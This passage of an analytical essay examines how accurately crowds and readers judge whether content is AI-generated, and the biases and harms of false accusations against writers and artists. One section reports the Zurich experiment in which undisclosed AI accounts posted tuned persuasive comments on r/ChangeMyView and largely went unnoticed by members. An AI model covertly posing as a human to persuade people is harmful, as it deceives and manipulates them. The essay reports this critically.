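At *r* = 0.1, 200 votes count as about 10 independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation that converts this effective number into the accuracy of a majority vote. The table applies it to 200 judges who are each right 66% of the time.

| Correlation between judges | Effective votes | Majority correct |
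|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 67 | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 18 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 73% |

In the example with misleading pictures, *r* is about 0.14, even though the judges never speak to each other, because the same pictures fool them. Elmas did not measure *r* on r/RealOrAI, but a value of about 0.3 would explain why the community performed like three independent judges. The previous section described many cues that could produce such a correlation, including the belief that a fancy word or an unusually readable passage points to AI.

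*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that crowds with the same correlation between pairs, *r*, can differ greatly in accuracy, depending on how the dependence arises. It also describes a 1992 result by Ladha that negative correlation can raise a majority's accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed. A forum might benefit in this way if some members looked for signs of AI and others looked for the original source.

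*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to nine language models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

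Human judges may be more varied than language models, so Kohli's correlation does not carry over to a forum. The study still gives reason not to assume that judges from different backgrounds make different mistakes. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate models, as platforms can do with people who send reports. This and similar methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

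### Copying earlier comments

Judges' answers can also become correlated when they read each other's. Suppose each commenter's private impression is right 66% of the time. The early commenters post their own impressions, but once either answer is two votes ahead, everyone who arrives later goes along with it. A newcomer can reasonably trust a two-vote lead over their own hunch.

The thread settles on the right answer 79% of the time and the wrong one 21%. These odds are the same whether 10 people comment or 10,000, because comments add no information once one side leads by two votes. A split of 200 people to almost nobody is therefore no stronger evidence than a vote of two to nil. If the first two commenters were careless, or wanted to harm the artist, later comments would make their accusation look like a consensus.

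Real commenters copy less mechanically than this, and some openly disagree. Reading earlier comments can also help, because when one person links to an original photograph, others can correct their judgements. Elmas acknowledges that copying may have inflated both the apparent agreement on r/RealOrAI and its measured accuracy, and plans to compare the first verdicts in each thread with later ones. Until someone makes that comparison, it is unclear how many independent opinions a typical thread contains.

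### The same crowd with a different base rate

About 42% of the evaluated posts on r/RealOrAI were AI-generated. Most forums don't have such an even mix, and the community's precision of 63% would be lower where AI content is rare. The table uses the study's recall of 0.80 and false-positive rate of 0.33 and varies only the share of AI content among 1,000 items.

| Share that is AI-generated | AI items caught | Real items called AI | Precision |
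|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 400 | 165 | 71% |
| One tenth | 80 | 297 | 21% |
| One fiftieth | 16 | 323 | 5% |

At these error rates, an accusation is more likely to be right than wrong only if AI content makes up more than about 29% of the items. If one item in fifty were AI-made, the crowd would wrongly accuse about 20 people for every AI item it caught.

These figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary material. Submitters on r/RealOrAI pick items that could plausibly be real or fake, and the moderators remove posts that don't meet this standard. Few people would suspect an ordinary holiday snap. If the false-positive rate were ten times lower, at 3.3%, precision would be 73% when 10% of the items were AI-generated and 33% when 2% were. But members of r/RealOrAI practise regularly and often learn the answers, so an ordinary crowd might do worse on the same items.

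A crowd also rarely judges every post on a forum. It gathers around posts that somebody has already accused, and AI content should be more common among those. How much more common depends on the first accuser's accuracy. If a tenth of posts are AI-written, the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study would be right in only one in nine accusations, so AI content would be barely more common among the posts they accused than on the forum as a whole. The experts would be right in three in four. In both cases, later commenters add evidence only if they notice something that the first accuser did not.

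### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

People on r/RealOrAI know that they are looking for AI. Members of r/ChangeMyView, the debating forum described in the first section, had no such prompt when a University of Zurich team ran undisclosed AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary the team wrote before the experiment ended, reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts.

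Sources differ on the final number of comments. *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) gives the moderators' figure of about 1,700, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed holds 1,532 comments from 33 accounts across 1,515 threads.

The researchers prepared their replies more carefully than someone who pastes in a chatbot's first answer. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and the account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. In one version of the experiment, the model was also trained on earlier comments that had changed people's minds on the forum.

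According to the researchers, members "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". Members gave the accounts more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. In the 478 posts that were still available, the people who had started the discussions marked between 9% and 18% of the AI comments as having changed their view, depending on the version, compared with 3% of comparable human comments.

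But public silence is weak evidence that nobody noticed. Logan MacGregor spotted one of the accounts as an ordinary member, before he became a moderator around the time the experiment ended. In an interview for Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, he says he first suspected a foreign government's misinformation campaign, then decided the account was a bot, but did not report it.

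The forum's rules may also have kept others quiet. In their announcement of the experiment, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators assured members that Rule 3 would not prevent them from discussing the fake accounts there, which implies that the rule normally restricts such accusations in the comments. More members may therefore have been privately suspicious than the threads suggest, but MacGregor's is the only documented case here.

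Reddit's own systems caught more of the fake accounts than its members did. The researchers told the moderators that they had started with 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. The other 13 carried on for months. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that Reddit's chief legal officer later said the company had detected many of the fake accounts. Yet the company did not learn of the experiment until it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its systems may have reacted to the accounts' behaviour rather than their writing.

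A warning would probably have helped members only a little. For *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues showed 203 people a real Reddit discussion beside an AI-generated one of the same length and asked which was human. They chose correctly 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Their accuracy was 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3 70B, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge. Both models are old, and the researchers gave them only a simple instruction to behave like Reddit users. The experiment also suggests that counting opinions in a thread can mislead, because one model may have written several comments that appear to come from different people who agree.

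AI posts were rare on r/ChangeMyView, which made the task there harder still. Ho reports that the 13 surviving accounts together posted 10 to 15 times a day, on a forum that averaged 7,000 posts a day. If members had examined every post and made errors at the same rate as r/RealOrAI, then on a day with 12 AI posts they would have caught about 10 of them and wrongly flagged about 2,300 human posts.

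## What do people mean when they call something AI-generated?

In the error rates in the previous sections, calling a work "AI" counts as a claim about who made it. That suits r/RealOrAI, whose members meet to judge whether works are AI-made, but elsewhere people call things AI without being asked. Someone who writes "this is AI" under a post may have examined it and reached a conclusion, or may just mean that it is boring or that its author is unwelcome. If most accusations are put-downs, teaching people to recognise AI text will not reduce them much.

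Researchers can study accusers' wording and stated reasons, and check whether the accused works resemble machine-made ones, but they cannot observe what an accuser believes.

### From "bot" to "slop"

Twitter users were accusing each other of being machines long before ChatGPT. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected the surviving English-language replies from April 2007 to December 2022 that contained the word "bot", excluding those where it appeared only in a username. Two annotators labelled 2,000 of the resulting 22.3 million replies by hand, and a language model trained on their labels classified about 9.1 million as accusing another user of being a bot.

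Accusations made up about 17% of the replies in an average year before 2017, and about 46% from 2017 onward. To see whether the meaning of "bot" had changed, the researchers trained models that place words close together when people use them in similar contexts. Up to 2016, its nearest neighbours included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and later "russian" and "foreigner".

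The targets of bot accusations also changed. In the early years, users accused accounts that repeated the same greeting, or companies that answered every complaint with the same sentence. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest clusters of accused tweets concerned political subjects such as vaccines, Donald Trump or Scottish independence. Another large cluster came from people calling each other bots. Assenmacher and colleagues conclude that "bot" had become a way to deny an opponent's humanity.

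People who use "bot" as an insult may still sincerely believe the accusation. Its neighbouring words also included "paid" and "operative", so some accusers may have meant a human propagandist, and they could have been right even if no software was involved.

Use of "slop" has risen faster. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, by Jason Miklian and John Katsos, used language models to judge a sample of 7,500 accusations of AI use from Hacker News and Reddit. The tenfold rise in pejorative labels between 2023 and 2026, mentioned in the first section, occurred on both platforms. "Slop" now accounts for 94% of the pejorative mentions.

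The increase seems specific to AI rather than a sign that people had become more cynical about everyone online. Miklian and Katsos also tracked older words for fake participation, such as "shill", a person paid to praise something, and "astroturf", a paid campaign that imitates grassroots support. Those words showed no comparable rise.

The comparison does not rule out a change in fashionable wording. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) notes that "AI slop" was Merriam-Webster's Word of the Year for 2025. Some people who would once have written "this reads like ChatGPT" may now use the current phrase without being any more hostile. The increase is also not evidence about accuracy, because a reader can correctly recognise AI text and still call it slop.

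Miklian and Katsos looked more closely at 300 confirmed accusations and coded each by its speech act (what the commenter was doing with the words). The dominant tone moved from mockery towards gatekeeping, in which commenters police what belongs in the forum, and towards protest about the wider system behind AI content. The sample is small for tracking change over time, since an even spread over two platforms and four calendar years would give fewer than 40 accusations per platform per year.

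Some uses of the phrase cannot be claims about authorship. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) quotes people who mocked Mark Zuckerberg for liking an AI-generated image on Facebook by writing that he "is AI slop". *AI Could Have Written This* (Sarkar, 2025) calls the phrase in its title a classist slur. Even that phrase does not literally mean that AI wrote the text, so an author cannot refute it by proving who did.

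In art forums, accusations were rare at first and often neutral in tone. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) covers 57 such forums on Reddit up to the end of 2023. In 0.49% of image posts from 2022 and 2023, the poster admitted using AI or a commenter attributed the post to AI. Across the whole dataset, commenters brought up AI use on a little under half of such posts, which suggests roughly two accusations per thousand images. The data are almost three years old, so the current rate could be very different.

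Comments attributing images to AI became more negative during 2023. In forums with no rule about AI images, the negative share rose from 28% early in the year to 51% in the last three months. In forums that banned AI images, it rose from 39% to 42%. Many early commenters may have just been remarking on how an image was made. Later commenters complained more often, at least in the forums without a rule.

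### Do the accused works look machine-made?

Accusers can be hostile without guessing, so a more direct test is to check whether the works they accuse have the marks of machine production. Miklian and Katsos compared comments that had drawn an accusation with matched comments that had not. They found that the features of prose that statistically distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which human text attracted accusations.

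Some mistaken accusers apply a good cue too widely, like the experts in Russell and colleagues' study who suspected journalists of using AI because they wrote "delve". If most false accusations arose this way, the main victims would be people whose style resembles AI writing. The matched test suggests that they are not, at least for the features it measured.

It cannot show how accurate accusations are overall, because it concerns only human text. Suppose members of a forum accuse 90 AI-written comments and 30 human-written comments chosen at random. No feature of the prose would predict which human-written comments they accused, yet three quarters of their accusations would be correct. To calculate that share for a real forum, researchers would need to know whether a person or an AI wrote each accused comment, and forums don't record this.

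The accusers may also have used evidence outside the measured features. A member who sees an account post ten long replies in five minutes has good reason to suspect it, whatever the prose looks like. So Miklian and Katsos go further than the test supports when they conclude that accusations serve to police perceived authenticity "without actually screening for AI".

Miklian and Katsos's explanation for the pattern is still plausible. Fluent prose used to take effort, so readers treated it as a sign that someone had thought about the subject. Now that anyone can produce it easily, readers look for other signs. Most of them cannot check who wrote a text, so an unreliable sign can spread through a community without anyone discovering that it fails. Miklian and Katsos add that better detection would not end the accusations, because accusations increasingly mark who belongs to the group. Whether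 they are right depends on how many accusers would still make the accusation if they knew it was false, which the wording of a comment cannot show.

The Twitter study compared accusations with scores from Botometer, software that gives an independent but imperfect estimate of how automated an account looks. Assenmacher and colleagues obtained scores for 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly accused with a phrase such as "you're a bot". More of these accounts had low scores than high ones, and accounts accused before 2017 scored much higher than those accused later.

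The number of people accusing an account also became less closely related to its Botometer score. The correlation between the two was 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 afterwards, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. Accounts with more than three accusers tended to have high scores in the early period, but later even accounts with many accusers could score high or low.

Botometer makes mistakes, and newer bots may be better at evading it. The surviving data may also understate how often accusers were right. In about 37% of the direct accusations, the accused tweet or account was no longer available. Twitter removed bots, so the missing accounts probably include some that users had identified correctly. But the scores fell as the vocabulary became more insulting and the subjects more political, and a change in what people meant by "bot" explains all three changes.

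On Twitter's blog in 2021, Yoel Roth, then a senior safety official at the company, described checking a set of suspected accounts one by one to see how many were automated, fake or part of a Russian campaign. He said that "the number was zero". This is one employee's recollection, and Twitter had an interest in playing down its bot problem.

Visibility may also explain who gets accused. Matatov and colleagues found that suspected images generally had more comments and upvotes than other posts, and jokingly proposed "Botwin's Law", that the more attention an item gets, the more likely someone is to suspect AI. This pattern could arise simply because more viewers mean more chances for an accusation. If each viewer has a one in 10,000 chance of making an accusation, a picture with 100 viewers has a 1% chance of attracting at least one, and one with 10,000 viewers has a 63% chance. Successful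 artists would then face more accusations even if nobody resented their success.

### What book reviewers give as reasons

People who leave low-star reviews on Amazon usually explain their complaints, so their reviews reveal more about an accuser's reasoning than one-line comments do. Dibia used a language model to find allegations of AI authorship in 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) and checked every flagged review by hand.

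| Book category | Critical reviews | Flagged as alleging AI authorship | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |

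Dibia concludes that suspicion appears in every category, but neither of the two flagged self-help reviews mentions AI. One dates from 2018 and speculates about a ghostwriter. That leaves 36 actual allegations of AI use, none of them in self-help.

Books about generative AI stand out, but all 13 allegations against them concern three titles, and nine of the 13 concern a single self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT. These books may stand out because they are more likely to contain AI text, or because their subject makes readers think of AI when they try to explain why a book disappointed them.

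As evidence for the second explanation, Dibia compares reviews that complained strongly about shallow content. In the three AI-related categories, 13.0% of these reviews (16 of 123) also alleged AI authorship, compared with 4.4% (6 of 136) in the three non-technical categories. But at least nine of those 16 reviews must be about the generative AI books, because the other two AI categories had only seven allegations in total. The difference could therefore come largely from a few books that really were machine-made. Self-published books also attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers, which fits the first explanation, because software probably wrote more of the self-published ones.

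Most of the reasons reviewers gave were weak evidence of authorship. Seven of the 36 reviewers gave no reason. Another 13 relied mainly on shallow content, poor writing or factual errors, which human authors also produce. Eight pointed to prose style, and one said the book did not sound like its famous author. Only seven relied mainly on something about how the book was made, such as an AI-generated picture or an author who did not seem to exist. Some reviewers treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the experts in Russell and colleagues' study treated flawless grammar as a sign of it.

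In 2024 and 2025, reviewers alleged that two books older than ChatGPT were AI-generated. These are the only allegations in the study that are certainly false. Dibia treats them as evidence that "AI-generated" is becoming a general word for formulaic writing.

Older books also allow a rough test of how common that usage is. Dibia's figures imply that books published before 2023 received 223 critical reviews, so these two allegations make up 0.9% of them. Of the 640 critical reviews of newer books, 34 (5.3%) alleged AI authorship. If "AI" were merely an insult for dull writing, reviewers should have used it about as often for older books. The gap suggests that many reviewers meant the claim literally, or at least avoided it when it was obviously impossible. However, the true gap is probably smaller, because an unknown number of the reviews of older books were written before ChatGPT, when nobody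 would have made the complaint.

### When several reviewers agree

Dibia distinguishes between "ambient" suspicion, in which a lone reviewer uses "AI-generated" as a criticism, and "corroborated" suspicion, in which several reviewers accuse the same book and cite specific evidence. Eight books drew two or more allegations, and for four of them, at least some reviewers pointed to signs of how the book was made. Two of the four were gardening books, and reviewers of one complained that its author did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants.

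Dibia describes corroborating reviewers as independent but does not test whether they influenced each other. Amazon first shows the reviews that customers voted most helpful, so someone about to write a one-star review may already have read an accusation. Dibia collected reviews in the same order, so the sample over-represents accusations that other customers had endorsed. For the most accused book, nine of the 18 critical reviews in the sample alleged AI authorship, but the book had 4,603 reviews averaging 4.1 stars.

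Reviewers who never read each other's reviews can still make the same mistake, which is the problem of correlated errors from the previous section. Four of the allegations concern one preparation guide for a computer security exam. The reviewers of security guides cited poor writing, prose style or no evidence. Dibia notes that such guides are formulaic by design because they follow the exam's published objectives. If four readers all mistake that formula for AI writing, their agreement adds little to the first reader's allegation.

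Researchers could look for copying by checking whether allegations cluster after the first prominent one and repeat its wording. Whether accusers reached their conclusions independently also matters less when the evidence is easy to check. If one reviewer says that an author has no trace outside Amazon, anyone can search for the name, and the number of people repeating the claim doesn't change the result. If four people write only that "this feels like AI", later readers have nothing to verify.

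### Suspecting people one disagrees with

Accusations on Twitter became more political, and they may reflect motivated suspicion, a tendency to doubt that opponents are genuine because one dislikes their opinions. Assenmacher and colleagues estimated the politics of 2,670 pairs of American accusers and accused from the political accounts they followed. Most accusations went from left-leaning users to right-leaning ones. Right-leaning users seldom accused each other, while left-leaning users did so more often.

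The pattern fits motivated suspicion but does not establish it, because people argue more with opponents and so have more occasions to accuse them, and one side may have had more bots. Assenmacher and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Halperin of 525 comments on Israeli politicians' Facebook posts around the 2019 election, which found that partisans used "bot" to belittle human right-wingers. Their use of the word as an insult does not show that disagreement made them more likely to believe an account was automated.

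An experiment can separate the two by showing everyone the same accounts. In *Disagree?* (2021), Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge whether each of 24 Twitter accounts belonged to a human or a bot. They expected participants to judge accounts that expressed opposing views to be bots, especially when it was unclear who ran the account. The results supported this only for a subgroup with more experience of social media and social bots.

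A press release from the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021) describes the finding more broadly, saying that supporters of each American party were suspicious of the other side's content. It also reports that participants with access to bot-detection software mostly used it to confirm an opinion they had already formed. If people use AI detectors the same way, a detector's result attached to an accusation may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the accuser might have ignored the opposite result.

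The subgroup result could be a fluke, but *Not our kind of crowd!* also found evidence of partisan bias in two datasets on American voters, the first a survey of 452 Twitter users. Partisanship distorted how people imagined bots and how well they identified them. Together, these results suggest that disagreement makes some people more suspicious, though it is unclear how many or by how much. If the subgroup result is right, knowing more about bots may increase the bias. That would resemble the JudgeGPT finding that familiarity with fake news raised suspicion more than accuracy.

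These studies concern automated accounts, so they are only indirect evidence about accusations of AI writing. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), which is closer to the subject, participants expected people they knew well to use chatbots for writing messages much less than the American population does. The researchers think this may be because people want to think well of their friends, but they call the evidence only suggestive. People may also know more about their friends' habits. In either case, strangers on a forum would face more suspicion than friends who write the same way.

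### A fair complaint with the wrong explanation

Someone who wrongly calls a book AI-generated may still be right that it is bad. In Dibia's study, the reviews that alleged AI authorship complained much more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviews did. One reviewer of a security guide, unsure why the writing was poor, suggested that it was AI slop, badly edited or the work of someone writing in a second language.

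The word "slop" encourages people to mix judgements about a text's quality with judgements about how it was made. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* cites a three-part definition: slop looks competent but lacks substance, takes far less labour than the same work would without AI, and can be mass-produced. A reader can judge the first part from the text, but usually has to guess at the other two because they concern how the text was made.

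Human writing can also read as slop. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) includes a human-written news story about a neighbourhood goldfish pond, in which annotators marked passages as slop for being wordy, vague or repetitive. They marked one passage both as slop and as a sign of a human author. A reader could reasonably object to those passages but would be wrong to conclude that a machine wrote them.

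People may make the opposite inference when they like something. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. If people attribute work they admire to humans and work that disappoints them to machines, they are partly judging quality when they judge authorship. Quality would be a sensible guide to authorship where machine-made work is usually worse, but it fails whenever a person writes badly or an AI system writes well.

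The complaint about quality is not always fair, either. Dibia cites a study by Shaib and colleagues in which professional copy-editors judged whether texts were slop. Their agreement ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If professionals differ this much, one reader's verdict of "slop" is weak evidence even about a text's quality.

When an author has presented a book as their own work, calling it AI-generated also implies that they deceived their readers. An author can respond to the criticism that a book is vague and repetitive by revising it, but a better second edition would not answer an accusation of deception.

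## Who is wrongly accused, and what does it cost?

A forum's records cannot easily show whether readers suspect some groups more than others, because members of different groups may write differently or use AI at different rates. An experiment can rule out both explanations by putting different names on comparable texts. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, did this for gender, race and nationality. They use "perceptual harms" to mean what people suffer when others believe they used AI, whether or not they did.

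### Gender, race and nationality

Participants from representative samples of American adults each rated four invented freelancers, who each had a name, a photo and a press release of 300 to 400 words. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half to sound more like AI. They made three sentences wordier and swapped common words for rarer ones, so that "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers". Each participant saw two freelancers from each group being compared, one with an edited press release and one with an unedited one.

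| Freelancers presented as | Participants | Judged AI-generated | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 334 | 42.2% / 35.3% | Yes |
| White / Black | 334 | 40.2% / 37.2% | No |
| East Asian / white American | 272 | 42.0% / 35.1% | Only in the simpler analysis |

All of these "AI" verdicts were false positives. But the researchers had told participants that the freelancers might have used AI, so ordinary readers would probably make fewer such mistakes.

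The gender gap came from the edited texts. With unedited texts, participants suspected men and women about equally often. Kadoma and colleagues suggest that people may think men are keener on technology, but did not test this.

The result for nationality is less certain. When the researchers added writing style to the analysis, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Style cannot have caused the gap, because participants saw edited and unedited texts equally often under both kinds of name. The fuller analysis may have estimated the gap less precisely, so the experiment still provides weak evidence that readers suspect people with East Asian names more. The experiment on race found no significant difference, but its sample was too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect.

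Participants were much less willing to hire freelancers they suspected of using AI. Those who saw no sign of AI put their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at around 70 to 80 out of 100, while those who strongly suspected AI put it at around 40. More suspicious participants also rated the writing lower. At the same level of suspicion, no group of freelancers was penalized more than another.

A group that attracts more suspicion still loses more overall. If strong suspicion lowers a freelancer's chance of getting a job by 35 percentage points and falls on an extra 7% of people with East Asian names, the group's average chance drops by about 2.5 points. That loss is concentrated among the people suspected, who each lose about half their chance of the job.

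These figures may overstate the damage suspicion does. The researchers controlled the names and the writing style but not the suspicion, so some participants may have disliked a press release before blaming AI, as some disappointed book reviewers seem to do. The hiring decision was also hypothetical.

### Writers and artists whose work resembles AI output

Other people may attract suspicion because of how they write. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe an autistic professor accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a false accusation. To test whether such stories reflect a wider pattern, they collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They ran the posts through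 a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2, an early language model.

The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of the autism forum posts and 1.2% of the others. After adjusting for other features of the text, they found that the odds of being flagged as AI were about 25% higher for posts from the autism forums in the first test and 50% higher in the second.

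In absolute terms, the gap is only four or five extra flags per thousand posts. The true gap between autistic and other writers could be larger, because some people who post in autism forums are not autistic and some who post elsewhere are. It could be smaller if the forums' different subjects affected the flagging or if some of the newer posts were AI-written.

It is unclear what led the detector to produce this gap. The usual explanation is that autistic people write more predictably, which detectors treat as a sign of AI, but the posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others and varied just as much in sentence length. The detector is also old, and the study involved no human judges. The evidence that forum members wrongly accuse autistic people more often is still anecdotal.

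Much of the evidence on people who write in a second language also concerns detection software. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors were more likely to flag texts by non-native English writers, whose word choice tends to be more predictable. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, responded that its own detector showed a significant difference only on texts under 300 words.

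In *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, Chakrabarty (2026), who researches AI's effect on literature, calls the 2023 finding "ancient history" because detectors have improved so much since then. He regards a newer detector, Pangram, as highly reliable. He may be right about the software, but better detectors don't necessarily improve human readers' judgment. Kadoma and colleagues suspect that some of their participants assumed freelancers with East Asian names would need AI to write good English.

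Fluent writers can also be accused because their writing is conventional. The Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial* points out that students follow essay formulas, lawyers use standard phrases and civil servants write in an official register. According to WHYY, Jenny Campbell, the Reddit user whom commenters repeatedly accused, was first accused after she answered a question about mental health using a formula she had learned: open with an affirmation, work through the problem and close with another affirmation. Campbell is deaf and relied on writing as a child because she struggled to make herself understood in other ways.

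Artists can have the same problem for a different reason. Commenters keep accusing the comic artist David Revoy despite his time-lapse recordings. He has published his work online for more than 20 years and says AI companies trained image generators on it without his consent. If a generator has learned to imitate a style, people who know that style mainly from generated pictures may mistake the originals for imitations. This would explain why, by his account, the accusations are getting stronger. But his collection only includes comments from people who doubted him, so it cannot show how common such doubts are.

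### Do Black writers face more suspicion?

Several of the best-known disputes of 2026 involve Black authors. Jerry Falade, whose agents withdrew his crime novel after rumours of AI use, told the Guardian that three Black authors had received major deals that year and then seen them "cancelled or disrupted" over suspicions about AI, whereas popular white writers talk openly about using AI and suffer no harm. Falade did not name the others, according to Katsha (2026) in *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations*, which also mentions the cases of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and H.M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth*. Ballard and Wolfe both deny using AI.

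NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that allegations of AI use hit several literary awards that year and that all the accused authors were nonwhite. Courquet-Lesaulnier's *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It* (October 2026) argues that publishing has a double standard. Executives promote AI as inevitable and use it themselves, she writes, but when Black writers succeed, everyone wants proof that a human did the work.

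Research outside publishing gives mixed results. *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI to Cheat* (Klein, 2024) reports a 2024 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 20% of Black teenagers said that someone had wrongly identified their schoolwork as AI-generated, compared with 7% of white teenagers. The survey relies on the teenagers' own word that the accusations were false, though it would take a large difference in honesty to explain a gap of that size. Kadoma and colleagues found no significant racial difference, but the freelancers in their experiment had written ordinary press releases. The experiment did not test how people react when a Black writer is unusually successful, which is what Falade and Courquet-Lesaulnier discuss.

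Chakrabarty objects that he knows of no research showing racial bias in the best current detectors. He also checked earlier work by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, the Zimbabwean winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing, after an article in The Atlantic questioned his winning story. Pangram rated two stories that Kundizeza wrote in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, as entirely human. This suggests that the detector does not simply misread his style. It does not prove that AI wrote the prizewinning story, and Chakrabarty himself wondered whether Kundizeza had edited it with Grammarly, a writing assistant that now includes generative AI. NPR describes Kundizeza as cleared of the allegations.

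Even an unbiased detector could lead to more accusations against authors of one race if people used it more on their books. Suppose that 5% of prominent books contain AI text, regardless of the author's race, and that a detector never makes a mistake. If critics test 60% of the books by Black authors and 10% of those by white authors, they will expose 3% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. Every accusation would be correct, but Black authors would be six times as likely to face one.

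To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to know which books critics chose to test, including those that passed and never made the news. Warner, in *Book Publishing Doesn’t Know What It Thinks About AI*, notes that *Shy Girl*, *Daggermouth* and Falade's novel are all genre fiction, which the publishing elite has long looked down on. That is another possible explanation for those three cases, but not for the prizes, which were for literary short stories. The publishing cases give good reason to suspect bias in who comes under scrutiny, but are too few to establish it.

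### Two withdrawn novels

Ballard published *Shy Girl* herself in February 2025. Hachette then released it in Britain and planned an American edition for spring 2026. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that readers had been raising alarms about the prose for months, but Hachette acted only when a newspaper got involved. According to The Washington Times (2026), Hachette cancelled the American edition a day after The New York Times presented evidence that the novel was AI-generated. It also stopped selling the book in Britain.

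Hachette said it had carried out a thorough review of the horror novel *Shy Girl*. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that the publisher concluded AI had generated large portions of the book. Pangram put the share at about 78%, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED article.

Ballard denies using AI herself. She told The New York Times that an acquaintance she had hired to work on the self-published version used AI tools, and 凤凰网 reports that she is seeking legal action. If her account is true, readers were right that the book contained AI text, but wrong if they accused her of using AI to write it. A detector cannot show who used AI, because it examines only the text. Ballard lost her American edition whether or not her account is true.

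Falade's case is harder to judge because his agents never said that AI had written the book. In an email to publishers that Katsha quotes, they called it "an incredible manuscript". They said they had asked him about AI during submission and had trusted his assurance that he had not used it for writing or editing, but could "no longer substantiate that". Niumata, in *The $2.5 Million Question*, traces their change of position to a meeting on 29 July at which the agents say Falade's story shifted.

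Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that Falade denies writing the book with AI but admits using it for research. He is a doctoral student in chemistry, and the SmarterArticles blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that he ran a model on his own computer and asked it about the chemistry of disposing of a body. He says he has time-stamped drafts and dated messages that show how the novel developed. His complaint that "no one asked me anything" seems to contradict his agents' account, unless he meant the people spreading the rumours.

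According to the same post, the agency did not run a detector on the manuscript because it had found Falade's explanation credible. Falade says a journalist submitted the unpublished novel to detection software without his consent and received a report that counted 46 em dashes and 18 sentences of the "not X, but Y" type. Such counts mean little without a comparison with other crime novels of similar length.

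Neither accusation has been proven false, and the one against Falade has not been proven true either. An author can lose a contract while the facts are still in dispute. An accusation can also spread widely before anyone has investigated it. In May 2026 Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor with a large following, posted that the Caribbean winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize looked "100% AI generated". According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), his theory gained support online before any major newspaper had reported on it. The story's author, Jamir Nazir, was still under suspicion when Global Voices published its article in June.

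### Acknowledged mistakes

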